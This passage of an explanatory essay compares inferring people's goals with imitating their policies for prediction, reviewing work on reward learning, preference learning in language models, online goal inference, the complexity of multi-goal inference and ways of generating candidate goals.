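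A further problem for predicting people is that the guarantee concerns how much reward the learned policy earns, and two policies can earn the same reward by different actions. In a second experiment, one of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm imitated each style from that single drive. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The human driver was in collision about 12% of the time and the imitation about 13%, so the imitation captured the aim. But the human spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the imitation only 32%, a difference that would matter a good deal to another driver trying to predict what the human would do.

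The saving depends on keeping k, the number of features, small. Abbeel and Ng point out that one feature for every combination of state and action can represent any reward. On the 10 by 10 grid that makes 400 features, and the bound then grows with the size of the habit table that learning goals was meant to avoid. A small set that only nearly expresses the true reward does limited harm, because the loss is at most proportional to the largest mismatch. As some evidence that simple rewards can describe real movement, Abbeel and Ng cite work in biomechanics in which hand-written rewards, such as keeping changes in acceleration small, explain complicated arm movements. Getting a system to find good features for itself is a separate problem.

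### When the reward is as complicated as the behaviour

A reward function can always encode a whole habit table. If the woman in the kitchen receives a reward of ln π(a | s) for taking action a in state s, where π is the table, then a planner that looks one step ahead with β = 1 reproduces the table exactly. But this reward has as many entries as the table, so learning it takes just as much data.

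*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about training language models to write what people prefer. None of its experiments involve predicting what a person will do, so it applies to predicting people only by analogy. Still, it compares learning a reward with learning a policy under unusually well-controlled conditions.

The policy here is the language model, which gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The data are pairs of texts, each labelled with the one people preferred. A direct method adjusts the policy until preferred texts become more probable than rejected ones. A two-stage method first trains a reward model, which gives a complete text a score r, and then trains the policy to write texts that score well. Both methods usually assume that people prefer the first text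 to the second with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two texts. This is the Boltzmann formula for a choice between two options.

In principle, training a reward model first cannot add information about what people prefer, because the reward model learns from the same comparisons as the direct method. Swamy and colleagues show that the two methods reach the same policy when the possible reward models match the possible policies. The direct method in effect uses the policy's own log-probability as the score of a text. If both methods choose from the same set of scores, they find the same best-fitting score, which is ln π for some policy π. The two-stage method then looks for a policy that gives each text a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward model's score. Since r is ln π, and exp(ln π) is π, this is the same policy that the direct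 method finds.

In practice, the two-stage method works better. The researchers trained models to summarise texts, using the same data, starting model, optimiser and settings for both methods. The reward model was the same network with one extra layer to produce a score. For the second stage, they drew 25 summaries of each text from the policy, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new training pair. They used GPT-4o, another language model, to judge the results. Across training sets of different sizes, the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

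They then examined five explanations that they or others had put forward.

- *Fresh samples from the policy are valuable in themselves.* The scores for those samples come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, so the samples carry no new information about people.
- *The two-stage method stays closer to the starting model.* Both methods used the same penalty for straying from it, and the gap remained.
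- *Extra samples make the optimisation easier.* Nearly tripling the number of texts that supplied samples barely improved the result.
- *Reward models make better use of varied data.* When all the training summaries came from a single model, the two-stage method still improved on the directly trained policy.
- *Reward models cope better with unfamiliar texts.* They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, which this explanation leaves unexplained.

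Swamy and colleagues hypothesise that a good reward for summaries is simpler than a good policy for writing them, and that training finds simple functions from less data. On this account, the first stage learns a simple reward, so the second has to consider only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, as 100 goals pick out 100 policies in the grid example. The hypothesis also fixes a weakness they observe in Ng and Russell's original claim, which implicitly assumes that there are far fewer reward functions than policies. In language models the two sets are about the same size, so any saving in data has to come from the learner's bias towards simple functions.

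If the hypothesis is right, the gain should disappear when the reward is no simpler than the policy. The researchers tested this in two ways. First, they simplified the behaviour by asking for two-word summaries, and the two-stage method gained at most about one percentage point. Second, they made the reward more complex by scoring each summary on how many words it shared, in order, with a human-written one. Even the simplest version of this reward has to store the human summary of every text, and a policy with access to that store could write perfect summaries by copying. The two-stage method gained nothing in this second test.

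A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which also fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis implies that the gap should close with unlimited data. It does close on the grid once the robot has seen every cell, but there was far too little data to show the same for summarisation. The researchers say only that they found less evidence against the hypothesis than against its rivals.

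Both tests have counterparts among people. If a man makes a single choice between the stairs and the lift, a reward for each option takes as many numbers as a probability for each, so there is little to gain from learning the reward. For language models, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that learning the reward and learning the policy need the same amount of data when each choice is a single step and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Now suppose a woman locks up her house every night by touching each window in an order that serves no purpose. A reward function that predicts this has to list the windows in order, like the reward that stores every human summary. The saving in data should be largest when one simple aim governs a long series of actions, as in crossing a city or cooking a meal.

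Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. An observer can learn what counts as a good route only from examples in which routes that reach the goal without crossing a wall rank above all others. Learning the best policy requires examples that show which direction is best at every cell.

*DDO-RM* (2026), a paper on improving a language model given a reward model, notes that learning the reward first can save data if the reward is easier to estimate than the policy, but that learning the policy directly can be better if the true reward lies outside the set of rewards being considered.

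### Is it easier to judge than to do?

The explanation from simple rewards draws on an idea from computer science, that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but its solution takes a minute to check. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) challenges one use of this idea.

Razin and colleagues start from the same observation as Swamy and colleagues, that a policy used as a judge is often less accurate than a separate reward model trained on the same data. They prove that a policy can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them. This counts against the natural explanation that the policy is less accurate because it has the harder job of learning both. The policy scores an answer by how much more probable the answer has become since training began. If correct answers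 become ten times as probable and wrong ones become no more probable, every correct answer scores above every wrong one. But a policy that originally wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts would now do so once in a hundred million, so it would still almost never produce one.

They confirmed this with a puzzle that involves finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network of connected points that visits every point exactly once. Finding one is hard in general, but checking a proposed trip is easy. After training on pairs of right and wrong trips, the policy picked the right one in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the separate reward model. But the policy could not produce any correct trips, even for networks it had seen in training.

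Razin and colleagues explain the usual gap in accuracy differently. They argue that a policy used as a judge relies more on an answer's exact wording than a reward model does. When they paraphrased or translated the answers, the policies lost more accuracy than the reward models did. When they changed the subject to mathematics or code, the policies did about as well as the reward models or better.

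This weakens part of Swamy and colleagues' argument, because they attributed the reward model's better accuracy to its having something simpler to learn. It doesn't affect the counting argument, which concerns how many hypotheses remain possible, and it doesn't directly explain the results with two-word summaries. But it shows that a learned reward can outperform a learned policy for reasons unrelated to the simplicity of goals, such as what the network attends to. If a goal-based model needs less data than a neural network to predict people's behaviour, researchers would need to rule out such differences before crediting the goals.

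The Hamiltonian cycles also illustrate the computation that planning requires, which the number of examples doesn't measure. A robot that can recognise a good route to the printer may still be unable to find one.

### When people do the same thing differently

The grid had one person with one policy, but real data come from many people, who may reach the same goal in different ways. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) studies how this variety affects learning, again in language models.

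One way to train a model to solve problems is to have it copy n correct solutions by an expert. Another is to let it write n solutions of its own, obtain a reward label for each based on whether and how quickly it reached the answer, and learn from those labels. If H is the maximum length of a solution, copying falls short of the expert by an amount of order H/√n in the worst case, while the shortfall from learning from labels is at most of order H/n. Reducing the shortfall to a tenth may therefore take a hundred times as much data with copying, but only ten times as much with labels.

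The result depends on two conditions. First, correct solutions to the same problem must vary widely in length, which makes them hard to copy. Second, the original model must have a reasonable chance of writing a solution clearly better than its own average, so that there are good solutions to label. Setlur and colleagues do not assume that judging a solution is easier to learn than writing one, so the objection from Hamiltonian cycles does not apply to their result.

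Their rates do not carry over to predicting people, because both the data and the aim differ. A robot in a kitchen sees what people do but gets no data on how well each crossing served the person who made it. A model that has to solve problems does best to find the shortest correct solution and ignore the others, but a forecaster has to predict how often people choose each option. If a third of people walk round the right-hand side of the table, the forecast should give that side a probability of one third.

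*Learn from What We HAVE* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot facing a closed door that looks the same whether it opens by a push or a pull. The same view can require different actions, much as people standing in the same spot move differently because they want different things. In simulation, the robot had to open a range of hinged and sliding objects. A network that proposed actions based on past attempts failed with 20% of the objects. When a second network used the past attempts to score several proposals and the robot took the highest-scoring one, failures fell to 2%.

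Li and colleagues cite the rates of 1/√n and 1/n as a reason to expect a few goals to take less data to learn than a policy, but choosing among several proposals helps by itself. In their example, each proposal is right 90% of the time and so is each score, and generating two proposals instead of one cuts failures from 10% to 3%. A forecaster doesn't get this benefit, because the person acts only once and doesn't ask the robot which action to take.

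The closed door does illustrate one reason that goals can need less data than a policy when predicting people. When a person's goal is hidden, her past steps help predict her next one, as they did in the corridor. A habit table can use those steps only if its rows record them. On the 10 by 10 grid, recording the last two steps along with the current cell turns 100 rows into as many as 1,600, and the bound for learning a deterministic policy rises from 1,416 examples to about 22,000. A robot that considers eight candidate goals doesn't need the extra rows, because it can use Bayes' rule to summarise her past steps as eight probabilities, one for each goal.

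## Is prediction from goals also cheaper to compute?

The robot must first plan for all eight goals. After that, using Bayes' rule to update their probabilities at each step takes little computation. A cloned policy does no planning when it predicts, only a lookup in the habit table or one pass through a trained network. Training the network also takes computation, but that happens before anyone walks into the kitchen.

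The computation needed to plan for a goal depends on the number of states. On the 10 by 10 grid, a simple planner can start at the goal and work outwards, recording how far away each cell is. It visits each of the 100 cells once and checks its four neighbours, which makes 400 checks per goal. The table lists this work alongside the number of examples from the counting bound.

| Candidate goals | Examples that suffice | Checks to plan for every goal |
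|---|---|---|
| 8 goals, 10 × 10 grid | 51 | 3,200 |
| 100 goals, 10 × 10 grid | 76 | 40,000 |
| 8 goals, 100 × 100 grid | 51 | 320,000 |
| 10,000 goals, 100 × 100 grid | 122 | 400,000,000 |

The number of examples grows slowly at most, while the amount of planning grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of cells.

This hardly matters on a bare floor, because an ordinary computer does 320,000 checks in a few milliseconds. But the computation grows quickly when a state includes more than a position. Each cupboard that may be open or shut doubles the number of states, so ten cupboards turn 100 cells into 102,400 states, and the robot has to plan over all of them for each goal.

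Once the robot has its plans, each new step takes only a few multiplications per goal, and the forecast is nearly as quick as a lookup in the habit table. When somebody moves a chair, the robot has to compute its plans again, but this is also when goals have their main advantage over habits.

A robot observing a person can limit its computation by planning a little at a time. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) show that following a person for T steps takes computation on the order of G × B × T, where G is the number of goals and B is the most computation the robot spends planning for one goal at each step. With eight goals, 20 steps and a limit of 100 search iterations, that comes to 16,000 iterations. The limit keeps computation low only if short bursts of planning are enough to tell the goals apart.

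### Planning no further than the person does

In the usual version of inverse planning, the observer works out the best action in every state for every goal before the person acts. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) that people don't plan this way. They plan a little way ahead, act, and plan again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. An observer who assumes this can put off most of the planning, and may never have to do it. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, has four steps.

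1. Set up several hypotheses for each goal. The main tests used ten per goal.

2. For each hypothesis, search for a plan that leads from the person's present state towards the goal, and stop after a randomly chosen number of states. The search favours promising states but sometimes strays, so two hypotheses with the same goal can have different plans, and some of the plans are bad ones.

3. When the person acts, multiply the weight of each hypothesis by the probability of seeing that result if the person were following its plan. The probability of a goal is its hypotheses' share of the total weight.

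4. Extend a plan only if the person has reached the end of it or has arrived in a state that it doesn't cover. Then return to step 3.

The algorithm needs to extend only a few plans at any moment. It can also recognise goals that people fail to reach. In one test task, a player moves through a maze of locked doors to collect a coloured gem, and each key works only once. A short-sighted player may use up a key on the nearest door and never get the gem. Some of the hypothesised plans are short-sighted in the same way, so the algorithm can still infer which gem the player wanted.

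Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with planning in advance by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly recalculates each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. The tasks were the maze, driving a taxi passenger across a small grid, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking a network of up to ten computer servers. The table gives times in seconds.

| Task | Goals | States | Start-up, planning in advance | Start-up, plan search | Each action, planning in advance | Each action, plan search |
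|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Maze with keys | 3 | about 10^5 | 3,326 | 3.3 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Block words | 5 | about 10^5 | 687 | 20.8 | 0.27 | 2.46 |
| Server attacks | 20 | about 10^30 | 18,038 | 375 | 0.75 | 6.60 |

Plan search saved time in every task except the smallest, where planning in advance was already quick. Plan search does less work at the start but more each time the person acts, so planning in advance could still take less time overall if someone watches the same maze for long enough. Based on the times in the table, that would happen after about 5,700 actions.

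That calculation is valid only if the plans made in advance are good, and in the larger tasks they weren't. After nearly an hour of computation on the maze, value iteration had not reached stable values. Three quarters of the way through each path, the goal it ranked most likely was correct 33% of the time in the maze and 5% of the time for the server attacks, the same as random guessing. Plan search was correct 74% and 87% of the time. In the taxi task, where value iteration could finish, it was correct 92% of the time, against 67% for plan search.

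The researchers also gave value iteration an unfair advantage by specifying in advance which states the paths would visit. With this information, it outperformed plan search late in the path on all four tasks. Much of plan search's lead therefore comes from concentrating computation on the states that matter, rather than from a better account of how people choose.

Most of these paths came from simulated players. When five people produced 30 paths each, plan search identified the right goal three quarters of the way through in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% with the blocks. These results are encouraging, but five people solving puzzles are a small sample of human behaviour. Speed is a more immediate obstacle for a robot. A person crossing a kitchen takes about two steps a second, but plan search needed at least 0.7 seconds for each action. Newer hardware and simpler floor plans would shorten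 this, but a cloned policy would predict much faster.

### Learning a policy for each goal

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) also avoids planning while somebody is walking. It keeps the list of goals but replaces the planner with a separate policy for each goal, learned from demonstrations by someone pursuing that goal. To infer the goal behind a new path, the system compares the observed actions with those each policy would have taken and picks the goal with the smallest average squared difference. This takes one batch of passes through the trained networks.

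Their method can also pick up habits that an error-free planner would miss. They describe a person whose grocery shop is north-east of home and whose workplace is south-east. Two routes to the shop are equally quick, but the person always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If the person sets off east today, a system that assumes only efficient routes would rate the shop and the workplace about equally likely. A policy learned from earlier shopping trips gives a low probability to starting east on the way to the shop, so work is the more likely destination.

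The researchers built a version of this on a 9 by 9 grid with two goals. They compared three versions of GRAIL, each of which learns the policies from demonstrations in a different way, with GRAQL, an earlier method that learns the value of each action for each goal by trial and error. Given between 20% and 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly. GRAQL did no better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between about 0.3 and 0.5.

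A planner could handle the park too, if somebody added "the shop by way of the park" to the list of goals or gave the park its own reward. GRAIL's advantage is that nobody needs to know about the park beforehand.

With six goals on the same grid, the results were closer. In one condition the simulated walker took the shortest path, and in the other it turned around needlessly before each action. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs. "Adversarial imitation" trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, and "adversarial inverse reinforcement learning" also learns a reward.

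| Walker and share of path seen | GRAQL | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation | Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Shortest path, 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Needless turns, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Needless turns, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAQL assumes efficient behaviour, and its score drops sharply when the walker makes needless turns. Behaviour cloning does slightly better with the needless turns than without them, presumably because it can learn them like any other pattern. When the walker was efficient and there were only two or four goals, GRAQL scored highest at every observed share of the path. The scores varied a good deal between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

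Behaviour cloning took about 5 seconds of training per goal, compared with 60 and 240 seconds for the two adversarial methods and about 300 for GRAQL. Behaviour cloning used seven demonstrations per goal, while GRAQL had to try around 200,000 combinations of state and action. Elhadad and colleagues also tested goal recognition on a simulated robot arm reaching for one of four targets. From only the first 2% of each noisy movement, behaviour cloning again recognised the target best, after less than half the training time of a reinforcement learning method called DRACO.

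These savings in computation require more data. A robot with a planner has to learn only which goal a person has, while a robot using GRAIL also needs demonstrations for every goal, each labelled with the goal being pursued. By the counting bound for the 10 by 10 grid, learning eight policies separately takes 8 × 1,416 = 11,328 examples, compared with 51 for choosing among eight goals with a planner. GRAIL used far fewer examples on its small grid, but the number still rises in proportion to the number of goals, as do training time and storage.

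These policies, like a separate habit table for each goal, are tied to the surroundings in which the demonstrator moved. Elhadad and colleagues kept the surroundings fixed in all their tests and left changes in them to future work. GRAIL's score measures how closely actions match rather than how probable they are, so a robot would have to turn the scores into probabilities before it could weigh several goals in its forecast.

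### Is it cheaper just to imitate?

Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, lists imitation among four ways in which people make sense of one another's actions, and counts the little computation it takes as an advantage. To infer a goal, an observer has to simulate what the person would have done if she had wanted something else. Imitation doesn't require this simulation, because the observer treats the action itself as the thing to achieve. Uchiyama adds that inverse reinforcement learning scales poorly in complex environments and that its users often restrict it to a closed set of tasks. The server attacks support this, since value iteration ran for five hours on them and learned nothing useful.

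In Uchiyama's example, an observer who has never heard of a postal service watches somebody post a letter. None of the goals the observer knows about explains why anyone would push paper through a slot in a box. More planning won't help, because the observer's model of the environment lacks the postal service that makes the action sensible. The observer can still copy the action after seeing it once. Uchiyama proposes that a puzzled observer can go further by supposing that the environment has hidden workings and exploring to find them.

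Copying an action is a good way to learn a skill, but a forecaster has to know when the person will do it again. After seeing someone post a letter once, an imitator can predict that a person holding an envelope beside the same box will push it through the slot. If the post office removes the box, the imitator can't predict what the person will do, while somebody who knows that the person wants to send a letter can expect them to walk to the next one. Uchiyama acknowledges that imitation is limited to what the observer has seen and lacks the flexibility of simulation. The paper is a short theoretical proposal about how people come to invent new behaviour, with no experiments. Its argument about computation is strongest where the same situations recur, and a robot would have little reason to plan in those situations anyway.

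### When people want several things at once

So far the person has had one goal from the list at a time. If the list has 20 goals and she has exactly one of them, the robot must solve 20 planning problems. If she may have any combination of the 20, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities. Each may need its own plan, because the best route for fetching coffee and opening the window may differ from the best route for doing either one alone.

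In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (2010), Blokpoel studies how much this matters for inferring goals. In the paper's example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen. He puts back a sour apple, finds a candy bar and eats it happily. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He might also have wanted to see how many bars were left, or to pretend that he hadn't heard her ask him to tidy his room.

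Blokpoel treats the probability of each action, given each combination of goals, as already known, so the results cover only the inference and not the computation needed for planning. The analysis starts with the fixed-goal, changing-goals and subgoal models from Baker and colleagues' experiments. All three are *tractable*, which means that a computer can find the most likely explanation in polynomial time, or time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

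When the son may have any number of goals at once, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a problem about goals. In 3SAT, the solver must set each variable to true or false so as to meet every condition in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false".

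Blokpoel turns each variable in a 3SAT puzzle into a goal that the person either has or lacks, and each condition into an action that the person takes exactly when the condition holds. Suppose the boy opens the cupboard if he is hungry, wants something sweet, or wants to count the candy bars, and leaves the apple if he isn't hungry or wants something sweet. Each action rules out some combinations of goals. An observer who can always find a combination that explains all the actions can also solve any 3SAT puzzle. The problem is hard because actions can depend on several goals together. If each action depended on only one known goal, the mother could consider the goals one by one.

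Every goal in this proof has just two values, yes and no, so the problem is NP-hard even when goals such as hunger don't vary by degree. Observing fewer or more actions doesn't make it tractable. Approximation isn't a general solution either. Blokpoel cites a proof that even approximating the most likely explanation is intractable in networks of this general kind.

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't show that computing time must grow exponentially, doubling with every few extra goals. The result concerns the hardest cases, and a mother who knows her son may rarely meet one.

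### What makes the inference manageable?

Blokpoel's thesis proposed that the problem would become tractable again if either the person pursued only a few goals at once or one explanation were far likelier than the others. In the kitchen example, the mother considers three degrees of hunger and whether her son wants something sweet, which makes six combinations. The most likely combination has a probability of 0.6 and the next 0.3, so she has a fairly clear favourite.

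*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) tightened these conditions. According to the summary of the results in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017), neither condition is known to be enough by itself.

| What stays small | Is the inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Actions observed, actions available and goals held at once | No |
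| Actions observed, actions available and values per goal | No |
| Goals held at once and values per goal | Yes |
| Doubt about the likeliest explanation and values per goal | Yes |

The number of possible combinations of goals depends on how many values each goal can take, as well as on how many goals the person holds. Three yes-or-no goals have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Three goals with 100 possible values each, such as a place to go, a thing to fetch and a person to meet, have 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations.

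Zeppi and Blokpoel use these results to test the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's idea of mindshaping, which holds that people understand one another quickly because teaching, imitation and social norms have made them behave alike. Zawidzki claims that this makes inferring other people's goals tractable. The claim sounds plausible, and if it were right, a robot among people who follow conventions could infer their goals more easily than the worst case suggests.

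They match each kind of convention with a quantity it might keep small. Rituals may limit how many actions an observer has to interpret. Norms may limit which actions are available, as when everyone at a ticket counter stands in line. Habits and codified customs may lead people to pursue fewer goals at once. Teaching may make actions less ambiguous, so that one explanation stands out.

Several of these effects together can still leave the inference intractable. For example, rituals, norms and customs could keep the first three quantities small, but this gives only the combination in the first row of the table. Both tractable combinations require few values per goal, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no social mechanism that keeps this number small. Sharing the same goals isn't enough, because a whole population can share a very large set of goals. Zeppi and Blokpoel's conclusion depends on the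 results proved so far, and somebody may still find a tractable combination that doesn't limit the values per goal.

A single goal can have many possible values. In a 2024 study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked people to guess which English word a player was spelling with lettered blocks. With 9 to 11 blocks, the player's goal could be any of about 150 to 800 words. Planning for each word in turn takes time proportional to the number of words, which can grow very fast as blocks are added.

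A robot's designer can supply the missing restriction by hand, by listing a few goals that a person might combine and a few values for each. The robot then has a manageable number of combinations to plan for and compare, however many things the people around it may want.

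## Where do the candidates come from, and what if the right one is missing?

The simplest source of candidates is a designer who knows the place. For the office corridor, the designer could walk round and write down the things that people go there to use. Fisac and colleagues do this for a small drone that shares a room with a walking person, using the spots that people often visit as candidate goals. This takes no data and little work, and researchers still rely on it. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that picks its moves so that a person's next action will reveal her goal. The designers wrote its bank of policies by hand and leave getting plausible goals from demonstrations or language models to future work.

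A hand-written list contains only what its designer thought of. Researchers have tried three ways to replace or extend it.

### Sorting people into types

The candidates can be learned from recorded behaviour. Fitting a single reward function to everybody's behaviour works badly when people want different things. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues) gives the example of readers who disagree about how detailed a chatbot's answers should be. A single reward fitted to all of them rates long and short answers about equally, which doesn't match either group's preferences.

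In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) first sort people into types and then learn one reward function for each type. In their main experiment, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Eighteen people first swapped roles with the robot, and each showed it three times how they would like it to drill. A program then sorted the 54 recorded action sequences into types.

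1. Choose a number of types, k. Give each type a random table of how probable each action is after each previous action.

2. Assign each sequence to the type whose table makes it most probable.

3. Recompute each table by counting which actions follow which in the sequences assigned to that type.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no sequence changes type.

The researchers ran this 20 times for each k from 2 to 10 and chose among the results using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit but subtracts a penalty for every extra number in the tables. The chosen result had two types. "Safe" people wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and "efficient" people wanted it to drill each screw straight away. The researchers then used Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to learn a reward function from each type's sequences.

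To test the sorting, the researchers left out one person at a time, formed the types from the other 17, and assigned that person to a type. These assignments matched a human expert's labels 96.5% of the time. In simulation, a robot that used the learned types and rewards did about as well as one that used types and rewards written by an expert, so the method spared an expert the work of writing them.

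These rewards describe what a person wants the robot to do. To predict what people will do, a designer would have to apply the same steps to people's own actions. The two types in this task were also easy to tell apart because they behaved very differently. The program can assign a newcomer only to a type it has already found, so someone who wanted the robot to leave the last screw undrilled would still be classed as "safe" or "efficient".

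### Learning the ingredients of goals

Types are less useful when people differ by degree, as drivers do. Abbeel and Ng's weighted features can represent such differences, but somebody has to choose the features. *Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) describes an algorithm, BASIS, that learns the features from its own past experience.

BASIS first learns by trial and error to do several tasks in the same surroundings, each with its own reward. A neural network learns one set of features, φ, for all the tasks, and each task gets its own short list of weights, w. The reward for action a in state s is the features multiplied by the weights, φ(s, a) · w. The network also learns *successor features*, ψ(s, a), which are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect to collect after taking action a in state s. The value of an action is then

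Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

When somebody demonstrates a new task, BASIS keeps φ and starts with the average of the weights from practice. It then adjusts the weights until the Boltzmann formula makes the demonstrated actions probable. It also adjusts ψ, because a person with different weights behaves differently and so collects different totals. Practice requires a simulator but no human demonstrations.

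In one test, each practice task rewarded picking one kind of fruit. The demonstrator then showed a mixed preference that BASIS had not encountered in practice, 80% for red fruit and 20% for orange. In this test and two simulated driving tasks, BASIS surpassed the best results of three rival methods with less than a third of the demonstrations. In the fruit task, however, it still fell 15 short of the expert's reward of 40 after 10,000 demonstrations. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must still choose practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrator will want, which is part of the work of writing a list of candidates.

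In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) instead learn the features from people's choices. Their data are pairs of texts, each labelled with the one a particular person preferred. A network learns features shared by everybody and a separate list of weights for each person. For a new person, the program keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, a standard statistical problem that takes little data.

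They tested this mainly on simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs. That makes 2^13 = 8,192 possible people. The network had to learn useful features itself. After ten choices by a new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's other choices correctly, where guessing would get 50%. The researchers also trained a network on the same choices without labels showing who had made each one. Fitting a new person's weights to this second network's features gave no better predictions than using one reward for everybody, so the labels were necessary for learning what different people can want.

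Their analysis also bears on whom to observe. Suppose m people each make n choices. For large m, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average error on these data and its average error on the whole population is at most about

√( 2 ln(2/δ) × (A/n + B) / m ).

Here A measures how much the error varies between choices by the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies between people. Collecting more choices from each person reduces only A/n, so reducing the effect of B takes more people. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is lowest with one choice from each person, although the program needs several choices from a person before it can fit their weights. If the same holds for movement, a robot's designer would learn more about what visitors may want by recording a few crossings from each of many people than by recording a year of crossings from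 one family.

A set of features can represent infinitely many goals, but it still can't represent a person who cares about something that no feature measures.

### Suggesting goals while the person acts

A program can also observe somebody's actions first and then generate goals that might explain them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues test this on the game with lettered blocks described earlier, in which a player may be spelling any of hundreds of words. Their program doesn't plan for every word. After each move, it does the following.

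1. Suggest a few words that would complete one of the partly built stacks, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together.

2. Plan how a player would spell each suggested word, and weight the word by how well that plan explains all the moves so far. Divide by how readily the program suggests the word, so that it doesn't win merely because it comes to mind easily.

3. Update the weights of the words kept from earlier moves, using Bayes' rule.

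4. Keep a small number of words, chosen at random in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the player puts "i" on top of "nk", and the program suggests "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of the "p" block, the program drops "pink", even though "ink" still fits it, because somebody spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover a block they were about to use.

The researchers compared the program with 100 people, who typed as many guesses as they liked. The table shows the average probability that the program and the people assigned to the true word. The "misleading letters" column covers games like the "pink" example, where the player's moves rule out some of the most obvious words.

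| Guesser | All games | Misleading letters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Planning for every possible word | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Suggesting and planning, keeping 2 words | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Suggesting and planning, keeping 10 words | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Suggesting 2 words without planning | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that keeping only two words at a time was as accurate overall as planning for hundreds. The two-word version also came closest to people's actual guesses. Planning helped most where the letters were misleading.

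This method can recover from a missing candidate because it makes new suggestions after every move. If it fails to suggest the right word or discards it, it may suggest that word later. It can still get stuck for a while. When a player spelling "mother" began with moves that looked like "atom" or "custom", both people and the two-word version kept those words as guesses for too long. The program can never suggest a word that isn't in its dictionary.

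Letter statistics work only for words, so researchers have begun to use language models to generate candidates for everyday situations. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one to answer questions about what people in a written or filmed story want or believe. The language model generates a few possibilities for each unknown, such as a person's goal or what she has seen. It then estimates the probabilities used in Bayes' rule, and the program discards unlikely possibilities before combining the rest. Without this filtering, the program was about as accurate but used 53% more tokens.

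AutoToM also selects which unknowns to consider. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts to arrange them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model leaves out her actions and goal and gives a probability of 0.50. This is too uncertain, so the program adds both. In general, it keeps adding unknowns or earlier events until the answer is certain enough to justify the extra computation.

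Zhang and colleagues report that the language model sometimes suggests irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges the probabilities of similar ones. The rule for when to stop looking for explanations also has a weakness, because the robot can be certain and wrong. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 0.69 for a coin toss. In the corridor, after she takes two steps left, the robot's probabilities of 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02 have an entropy of only 0.26. A robot that stopped looking once it was fairly sure would stop there, even if she had no interest in the printer.

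### She stops at cell 2

Suppose the woman in the corridor has come to make a phone call, and the best reception is at cell 2. She takes two steps left from cell 4 to cell 2 and stays there. The robot's list still contains only the printer at cell 1, the noticeboard at cell 4 and the lift at cell 7.

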